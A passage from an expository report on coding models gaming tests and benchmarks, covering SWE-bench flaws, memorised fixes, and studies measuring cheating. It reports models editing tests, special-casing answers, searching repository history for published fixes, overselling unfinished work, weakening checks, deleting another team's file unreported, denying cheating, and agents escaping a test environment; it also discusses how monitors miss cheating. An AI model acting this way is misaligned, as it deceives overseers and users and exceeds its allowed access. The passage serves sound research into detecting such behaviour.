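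Two of the four models behaved worse after reading the invented documents, before they had practiced cheating. Anthropic had found no such effect. Permission to cheat didn't clearly reduce misconduct, and some of the highest rates came from runs that used it. Test-based rewards can therefore cause wider misconduct in some models, but the size of the effect, and whether permission prevents it, seem to depend on the model and how it was trained.

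### Learning to please the grader

A model might learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is a more general strategy than any particular cheat. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves like an obedient one as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends.

To test whether a model follows the grader's preferences or the users', the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about those preferences. They did this by training the copies on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks in Python code and users preferred single ones. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both kinds of quotation mark work equally well in Python, so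 if the first copy uses more double quotes than the second, the model is following the grader's preference.

They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law. This suggests that later versions became more sensitive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

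Another experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
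| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite in each case. The late version's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded, and it was the more honest of the two versions when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

Training on flawed tests can strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used unit tests to train two models, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how much beliefs about the grader changed the models' choice between two equivalent ways of building a list. After this training, the effect rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned more than how to edit them.

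The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and other training methods might have a different effect. But if reward-seeking is common, adding more tasks and stricter tests may not remove it, because a model that correctly predicts what the new tests check will still receive the full reward.

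## SWE-bench: passing tests as a benchmark

AI companies also use tests from old pull requests in benchmarks that compare finished models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known one for coding agents. The best model in 2023 solved 2 per cent of its tasks. By early 2026, the best score on its most popular version was about 80 per cent, and OpenAI had stopped trusting that version.

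### Making and scoring the tasks

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks. The average issue is 195 words long, the average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the programmer's fix adds or removes 33 lines on average.

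A script grades each patch as in training, with tests the agent hasn't seen, and the score is the percentage of issues resolved. Claude 2 had the best score in 2023, at 1.96 per cent.

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. One issue from the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` parameter. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording the maintainers had chosen while discussing the pull request, so an agent that only made the parameter work would fail.

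To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators on a smaller version, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). It hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers on each, and dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault. The developers flagged 61.1 per cent of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3 per cent for vague descriptions. OpenAI dropped 68.3 per cent and chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so. GPT-4o's best score was 16 per cent on the original benchmark and 33.2 per cent on the smaller version. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase was not only due to an easier mix of tasks.

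One task that survived comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. Its function `kernS` turns text into a formula. According to the issue, the function crashes on "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it uses a variable called `kern` before giving it a value. The agent has to find the function, work out when the variable has no value and change the code. The original fix added one check, that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The script runs this check along with the tests that already passed. A developer who screened the task gave its tests the best possible rating.

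That rating measured only whether the tests would accept correct patches. Screeners could mention other problems in a comment, but they did not rate how well the tests would catch wrong patches. A patch that returned the right formula for this one text but crashed on similar ones would pass.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

SWE-bench's script made this weakness worse by running only the test files that the original pull request had changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on three agents' passing patches from Verified. On average, 7.8 per cent of the patches failed.

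They also had a model write tests that would pass on either the agent's patch or the programmer's fix but fail on the other. These tests showed that 29.6 per cent of the passing patches behaved differently from the programmer's fix. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6 per cent certainly wrong. They estimate that wrong patches had raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points. In one case, SymPy was rejecting ordinary points as "imaginary" when a certain setting was off. The agent's patch disabled the check whenever the setting was off, so SymPy then accepted points that really were imaginary. GenProg's supposed repair of libtiff had worked in much the same way.

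*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests and found gaps in the existing tests for 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. It also found faults in the program that reads the test results. If a result took up two lines of the log, the program could mistake a comment for the test's name. For example, it recorded one test as "Regression for #9362". Such errors affected 271 of the 500 tasks. Adding the new tests and correcting the program turned 169 passes on Verified into failures.

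*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later found far more wrong patches. GPT-5 wrote extra tests, including some for relevant code that no test had reached. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them. This is mutation testing with a model choosing the faults. The first round of tests lowered the average agent's score by 10.3 points. Adding the tests for unreached code increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding those based on wrong patches increased it to 14.6.

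The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or 19.8 per cent. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches, about 1 per cent, so the measured error rate depends heavily on how thorough the audit is.

Some of the 2,184 rejections may be unfair. Yu, Cao and colleagues found 53 tasks in which their new tests required details of the original fix, and they corrected those tests. Excluding these tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to 15.2 per cent. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6 per cent, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with bad new tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests would reject. Their main example is also debatable, because its 25 patches fail when a database password is a number instead of text, a case that the issue,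 as they summarise it, does not mention.

Weak tests don't necessarily explain why agents pass a task. Rajan found that 134 public submissions passed tasks with exploitable tests 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of this gap arose because many of the other tasks are hard to pass by any means. The submissions passed exploitable tasks only modestly more often than tasks that the attacking model could pass.

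### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's screening had missed many unfair tests as well. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company re-examined 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 per cent had serious faults:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any patch that gave the function another name failed.
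- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One pull request had fixed three issues, but the description covered only the last.
- The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed. But 59.4 per cent of the 138 chosen tasks is 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If an agent could pass those 82 only by guessing or remembering the answer, an agent that did neither would score at most about 84 per cent, and the best model had already reached 80.9 per cent. About eight months earlier, Brand and Denain (2025) had inspected 40 hard tasks for *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* and estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the benchmark was faulty.

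### Tests written for one change

SWE-bench's tests can be too narrow or too weak because each was written to check one patch, which a maintainer would read before merging. A programmer who adds a function called `get_annotation` can safely use that name in the test, and the test can be thin because the maintainer may catch what it misses. SWE-bench reuses the test to grade every patch that any agent might write, and nobody reads those patches. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass.

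Software teams make the same mistake when they set targets for story points, which are meant for planning, or for coverage, which is meant to help find untested code. A test suite that has worked well for a project for years may likewise be a valid check on one reviewed change but a poor way to grade a thousand unreviewed ones. Kaner and Bond's advice to validate every metric therefore applies again whenever someone uses the metric for a new purpose.

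### Answers in the project's history

An agent can also pass by finding the published fix, as the Qwen Team's and Xiaomi's models did in training. Each SWE-bench task gives the agent a copy of the repository, including its history. According to NIST, the US standards agency, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered in 2025 that agents were searching this history for information about later changes to the code. SWE-bench's maintainers had tried to hide the later commits but missed some.

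Copying can raise a score substantially. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench, copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the history. Excluding those answers lowers the score to about 61 per cent, although the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

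This leak is easier to close than the gaps in the tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research group now deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks network access. The code editor company Cursor replaces the history with a single commit, restores it only for scoring, and allows downloads only from approved package registries. When Cursor reran two benchmarks under these rules, it found a growing gap between the ordinary and the stricter scores.

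### Fixes remembered from training

Blocking access to a fix doesn't help if it was in the model's training data. SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, and companies train models on public code. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared scores on pull requests from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both, so they thought models were unlikely to "cheat" by reproducing newer versions of a project. GPT-4 was the exception, but they had tested it on only a quarter of the tasks.

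By 2026, models had clearly memorized some answers. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per task, to test what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the fix or the exact description for some tasks. Gemini could reproduce a task's fix, including the line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for hints.

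OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the models had memorised, so nobody can subtract the effect from their scores. The 31 surprising successes account for 6.2 points, but some may have been good guesses, and memorisation could also have helped with ordinary tasks. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a study by Liang and colleagues in which models did worse on issues from outside SWE-bench. This could be because the models had memorised SWE-bench tasks or because the outside issues were harder.

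Memorization especially helps when a test is unfair, because a model trained on the fix can reproduce the names and messages the test requires. As models approach the maximum score, a larger share of the unsolved tasks have unfair tests, so further gains may come mostly from memorization.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, citing unfair tests and memorised fixes. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, but the company no longer believed that such gains reflected better programming. It advised other developers to stop reporting Verified scores too and to use SWE-Bench Pro instead.

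### SWE-Bench Pro and later repairs

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks in several programming languages. To reduce memorisation, Scale AI took its public tasks from projects with strong copyleft licences. These licences require people who distribute modified versions to share their code, which may deter companies from training on the code. Other tasks come from start-ups' private code. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, a professional engineer reviewed every task, clarified the description and removed ambiguous tests. The best models scored about 23 per cent on the public tasks at launch, compared with more than 70 per cent on Verified.

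Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3 per cent. OpenAI then audited the benchmark it had recommended and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently, which put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken. It found the three faults already seen in Verified (narrow tests, missing requirements and weak tests), as well as task descriptions that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. It withdrew its recommendation and called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks for the purpose.

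If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these are easy to pass because their tests are weak. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The audit may also have missed faults, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged.

The harder tasks in SWE-bench Pro did not come with better tests. When Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, the average score fell by 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified. The two drops are hard to compare, however, because they picked only Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed.

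At least two groups have since repaired Pro. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 fixed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, which took engineers 404 hours, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, and 23 still accepted a wrong patch. Zheng and colleagues dealt with leaks as well as tests. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that agents could reach the fix through the project's history and find hidden test material on the computer where they worked.

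Benchmarks for other kinds of agents have the same problem. In May 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues introduced BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to look for ways to cheat on a benchmark. They tried it on ten popular agent benchmarks, covering web browsing and desktop use as well as programming. On nine of them, it obtained near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On four of the better-designed benchmarks, alternating attacks with repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to less than 10 per cent. BenchJack was built to find exploits, so these results don't measure how often ordinary models use them.

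### When a flawed benchmark can still rank models

A flawed benchmark can still rank agents correctly if its flaws raise or lower all their scores by about the same amount. If better tests lower two agents' scores, the leader stays ahead as long as its lead was larger than the difference between the two drops.

The five leading agents in the SWE-ABS audit were too close together for this:

| Agent | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Rank among 30 agents |
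|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4th to 3rd |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5th to 6th |

TRAE had led live-SWE-agent by 1.4 points, but its score fell by 4.6 points more than live-SWE-agent's. The original lead was only seven tasks out of 500, so it could have been luck even with perfect tests. Across all 30 agents, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, compared with 0.98 with UTBoost's weaker tests. The agents averaged about 74 per cent, close to the top score, so small changes could easily reorder them. The benchmark probably separates strong agents from weak ones much better than a correlation of 0.82 suggests.

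SWE-bench also remains good evidence of progress over several years. Scores have risen from 2 to nearly 80 per cent. Verified is easier than the original SWE-bench, and some passing patches are wrong, but these problems cannot account for the rise. Removing a fifth of the passes would still leave a score above 60 per cent. Brand and Denain argued in 2025 that a score near the maximum would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects by themselves. They cautioned that about 90 per cent of the tasks would each take an experienced engineer an hour or less and that nearly half come from Django, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model can design a new system or work in unfamiliar private code.

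A fair ranking of models also needs a common scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. GPT-4o scored 23 per cent on Verified with one scaffold and 33.2 per cent with another. A leaderboard that lets each company choose its own scaffold ranks combinations of model and scaffold, so a weaker model with a better scaffold can rank above a stronger model.

The defence fails when models differ in how readily they cheat or how much they have memorised. NIST notes that loopholes in effect penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions. IQuest-Coder-V1 would have ranked above all five agents in the table with its claimed 81.4 per cent, but far below their original scores with 61 per cent. Companies face the same problem when they compare two versions of their own model. The Qwen Team's unmonitored model, for example, got higher raw test scores than the one that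 had learned not to look up fixes.

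## How often released coding models cheat on tests

Benchmarks that ignore cheating favour the models that cheat most, so anyone comparing models needs to know how often each one does it. Cheating is hard to count because, when done well, it looks like an honest pass. Researchers either set tasks in which cheating leaves an unmistakable trace or inspect finished work for signs of it.

### Tasks with no honest solution

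In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made tests contradict the task description, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. They had a language model alter tests from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. In "one-off" tasks, the model changed one expected answer, as if the shop's test required 8.50 when the description called for 8.49. In "conflicting" tasks, it kept the right answer but also required a wrong one for the same input. The agents could open and edit the tests, but they were told not to edit them and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description.

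An honest agent would pass none of these tasks. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and o3 passed 49 per cent. Cheating was much rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks.

The models cheated in four ways. They edited the tests, wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer, returned objects that compared as equal to anything, or counted the calls to a function so that it could return a different result for the same input the second time. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. Making the tests read-only was therefore most effective against models like Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests stopped nearly all successful cheating, but the agents then solved fewer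 of the original, solvable tasks.

On the short problems, cheating rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. With conflicting tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under the loosest instructions, which told them to follow the description and pass all the tests. Nobody could obey both commands, so this result alone is weak evidence of misconduct. But the rates stayed above 85 per cent when Zhong and colleagues removed the command to pass the tests. Under the strictest instructions, the rates fell to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3.

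On SWE-bench, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66 to 54 per cent. Letting the agent end the task by asking for human help worked better, cutting the rate from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, although Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Some of the cheating thus seems to have come from a set-up that kept sending failed work back for another try.

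### Planted shortcuts

Most real tasks have an honest solution, and an agent may behave better when it can find one. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) kept 89 tasks from an existing benchmark unchanged but added a folder with the solution and the hidden tests, as if someone had left it there by accident. Monitoring software recorded whether the agent opened those files, so nobody had to judge whether it had cheated.

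They ran each agent under five conditions, one with no warning and four with increasingly specific warnings. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent opened the files under four of the five conditions.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read that folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
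| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The vague warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate went up, but this could be chance, since each condition had only about 87 tasks. Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic, since a company can forbid cheating in general but can't name a loophole it doesn't know about. Even under the explicit ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that the instruction forbade reading the files but not running them.

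Opening a file is not always dishonest. The notice in the folder, as printed in the paper, describes the contents but doesn't tell anyone to stay out, so an agent given no warning broke no stated rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. That run counts the same as one in which Gemini reused the solution code. But the monitoring detects only the planted shortcut, so the total rate of cheating could be higher.

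*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also gave agents tasks with honest solutions and tempting shortcuts, but the tasks were longer, such as searching logs or training a small model. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero found that the checker never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with made-up accuracy figures. Across 13 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Removing the easy shortcuts cut the average rate from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without lowering the success rate. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

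### Looking for cheats in finished work

A company can't plant shortcuts in its customers' projects, so it also needs to recognise cheating in ordinary work. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways to detect it: held-out tests, a language model judge, and a check for changes to the test files. They gave agents LiveCodeBench problems in an environment where the agents could easily special-case the tests or edit them. They also reviewed the agents' work themselves. They saw explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, and by Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.

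The model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. Held-out tests alone can't distinguish cheating from error, because an honest mistake fails them just as a special-cased answer does. They exposed GenProg's bad patches well, but the goal there was to find out whether a patch was wrong.

Model monitors catch less cheating when there is more to read. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheats on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. A company that used such a monitor for repository work could miss about half of the cheating and so report only about half the true rate.

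### From o3 to the models of late 2026

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. The models disavowed such strategies when asked, so they did not simply misunderstand what users wanted. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which it could see the scoring code. It cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks in which it generally could not see the code. The two sets differ in other ways, but the 43-fold gap shows that how often o3 cheats depends heavily on its opportunity to do so.

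Asking o3 to use the intended methods did not reduce its cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the AI safety organisation MIRI, reports METR's cheating rates for o3 as 80 per cent with the original prompt and 95 per cent with that request added. Newer models respond better to such requests, judging by Roth's experiment, in which the rates halved.

Released models still cheat. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of them would not admit it when asked.

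Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models look for a leaked answer when there is none. Nine models attempted 20 tasks from Linux and two other large projects, three times each. Gui had blocked the network and removed later commits from each project's history, but nearly every model still looked for an answer. They often began honestly, got stuck, and then searched the history for the published fix. Some then searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

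In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the repository. In another, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that the project had published a fix and tried to download it. When the download failed, it worked out its own fix.

At least one model made such an attempt on every task except two simple ones, which were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing file type. Claude Opus 4.8 had only one recorded search, for installed packages while repairing a build system, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui did not test OpenAI's models and doesn't rank the others. The study counts attempts in a sealed environment where none could succeed, so it measures how often models try and provides little evidence about how many scores are false. Gui attributes the attempts to training on tasks that leaked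 their answers.

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds results for other models and some details of the method.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
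|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences at the top mean little. Each scenario ran five times, which makes 125 runs per model if none failed, so a rate of 0.8 per cent would mean cheating in a single run. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But chance can't explain the gap between 4.1 and 62.8 per cent. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so models from the same company can differ greatly.

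Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than cheating on tests. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. A low score on this benchmark is therefore evidence that an agent is generally careful, which is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't measure how often the agent cheats on tests.

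A model may also behave better because it detects signs of a test. OpenAI lists this evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops companies from training on them, but a scenario might still look artificial to a model.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

Claude Opus 5 has taken four of these tests, with very different results:

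| Test | What counts as cheating | Rate for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Passing tests that contradict the task | 78% or more |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, no warning | Opening the planted solution or tests | 30.7% |
| Gray Swan | Fooling the scorer or crossing a boundary | 14.1% |
| EvilGenie | Special-casing or editing tests for short problems | 2% or less |

Roth and colleagues ran four models on both ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. Each cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the impossible tasks and at most 2 per cent of the EvilGenie tasks. As Thaman points out, ImpossibleBench shows whether a model will fake a solution when no real one exists, while a benchmark with solvable tasks shows whether it takes a shortcut it doesn't need. A model could easily do one without the other.

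The tests rank the models in different orders. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on Roth's benchmark and least often on ImpossibleBench. So no conversion factor can turn one test's rate into another's, and a model's cheating rate has no meaning without the test, the instructions and the scaffold. Scaffolds may also account for some of the differences within Roth's table, because the Claude, GPT and Gemini models each ran in their own company's scaffold, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 shared another.

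Cheating rates are most informative when only one thing changes between measurements. GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent because it had the option to ask for help, since the model and the tasks stayed the same. A company can check whether its new model cheats less than its old one by changing only the model.

### Cheating in ordinary use

Benchmarks of cheating give coding agents far more incentive to cheat than ordinary work does. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for misconduct in about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, drawn from the public collection SWE-chat and from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. A language model checked each session against a rubric for two kinds of misconduct. "Overselling" meant presenting work as more complete or certain than it was, and "monitor evasion" meant weakening checks or reviews without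 permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences.

| Severe misconduct | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

One agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then announced that it had converted the tests. Other agents disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't do so, or claimed approvals that reviewing agents had never given.

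For someone who starts ten sessions a day, a rate of 1.8 per cent means a severe false report about every five or six working days. At Transluce's rate of 0.1 per cent, it would be about every 100 days. The study doesn't establish why the two groups differ. The users, tasks and models were all different, and Zhang warns against comparing models for the same reason. The judge's mistakes also matter more when the behaviour is rare. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent sessions, more than half of the reported cases would be false. Zhang designed the rubrics to avoid false positives in severe cases, so the error is probably smaller than that, but the rubrics may also miss some real cases.

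Companies can keep differences between users from skewing a comparison of two models by running both on the same tasks. OpenAI did this in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol, another OpenAI model. This is good evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol on OpenAI's work, but the ratio doesn't show how common the misconduct was.

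### How cheating spreads between agents

All these rates describe agents working alone, but companies increasingly run them in teams that share code and messages. Faisal describes an extreme case from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the scorer. They also broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

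In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how this kind of behaviour spreads. Each agent received instructions not to cheat and a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code anyway or report the test. Before submitting, agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, marked as accepted or rejected.

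Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat was usually enough to prompt more cheating, and for GPT-4.1 it raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent.

The label "accepted" seems to act as permission. When Vaid added a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Among agents working alone with nothing to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But permission can't be the whole explanation. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. A rejected cheat still shows agents how to get past the test, so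 deleting it from the record would be safer than leaving it there with a label.

Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning about the faulty test cut this number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

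Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results don't apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Earlier Claude models did cheat in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, which showed agents ten passing submissions from a model that had learned to cheat. When those submissions cheated with a configuration file that looked like an ordinary part of a test set-up, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9 per cent of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 18.6 per cent when the examples instead ended the program early, which looks out of place in a solution.

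People also follow the example of others. Vaid cites psychological experiments in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that someone else had. The evidence about software metrics is thinner. The staff who hid bugs on Post-It notes clearly shared the trick, but Kaner doesn't say how it spread or whether anyone refused. His anecdote fits the idea that people take others' rule-breaking as permission, since a cubicle wall covered in notes is about as visible as a team's record, and nobody seems to have objected.

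A programmer who learns to game a metric can take the trick to the next project or employer, but clearing a coding agent's memory removes most of the habit. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents with no such history. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Clearing the memory won't help if the company later trains a model on the team's accepted work, because the cheats would be among the examples.

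## Merge decisions by project maintainers

A maintainer who reads a patch before merging it can refuse one that hard-codes an answer or deletes a feature, even if it passes every test. A merge therefore seems a better signal than a test result, and it is easy to collect because GitHub records the outcome of every pull request. But maintainers also close some pull requests that contain good code and merge others without reading them. Researchers had documented much of this among human programmers before agents began opening pull requests.

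### What predicts a merge among people

*An Exploratory Study of the Pull-based Software Development Model* (Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen, 2014) examined 291 projects and found that a fairly small number of factors affected the decision to merge. The main ones, according to a summary in *A Preliminary Analysis on the Effects of Propensity to Trust* (2017), were whether the change touched code under active development and how well its tests covered it. Technical reasons accounted for a small minority of rejections. For example, if two people fix the same rounding bug, the maintainer will merge one patch and close the other, however good it is.

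Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2014) interviewed 47 GitHub users and studied 20 pull requests in depth. *Replication Can Improve Prior Results* (Chen, Stolee and Menzies, 2019) reports that the 2014 study found that a core team sometimes rejected a pull request and then met its goal with one of its own. One of the 20 was an outsider's bug fix for a contacts app. A crowd worker who analysed it for the replication reported that nobody disputed that the problem needed solving, but that the core team preferred its own solution. GitHub shows the request only as closed, although the bug report and the first attempt had been useful.

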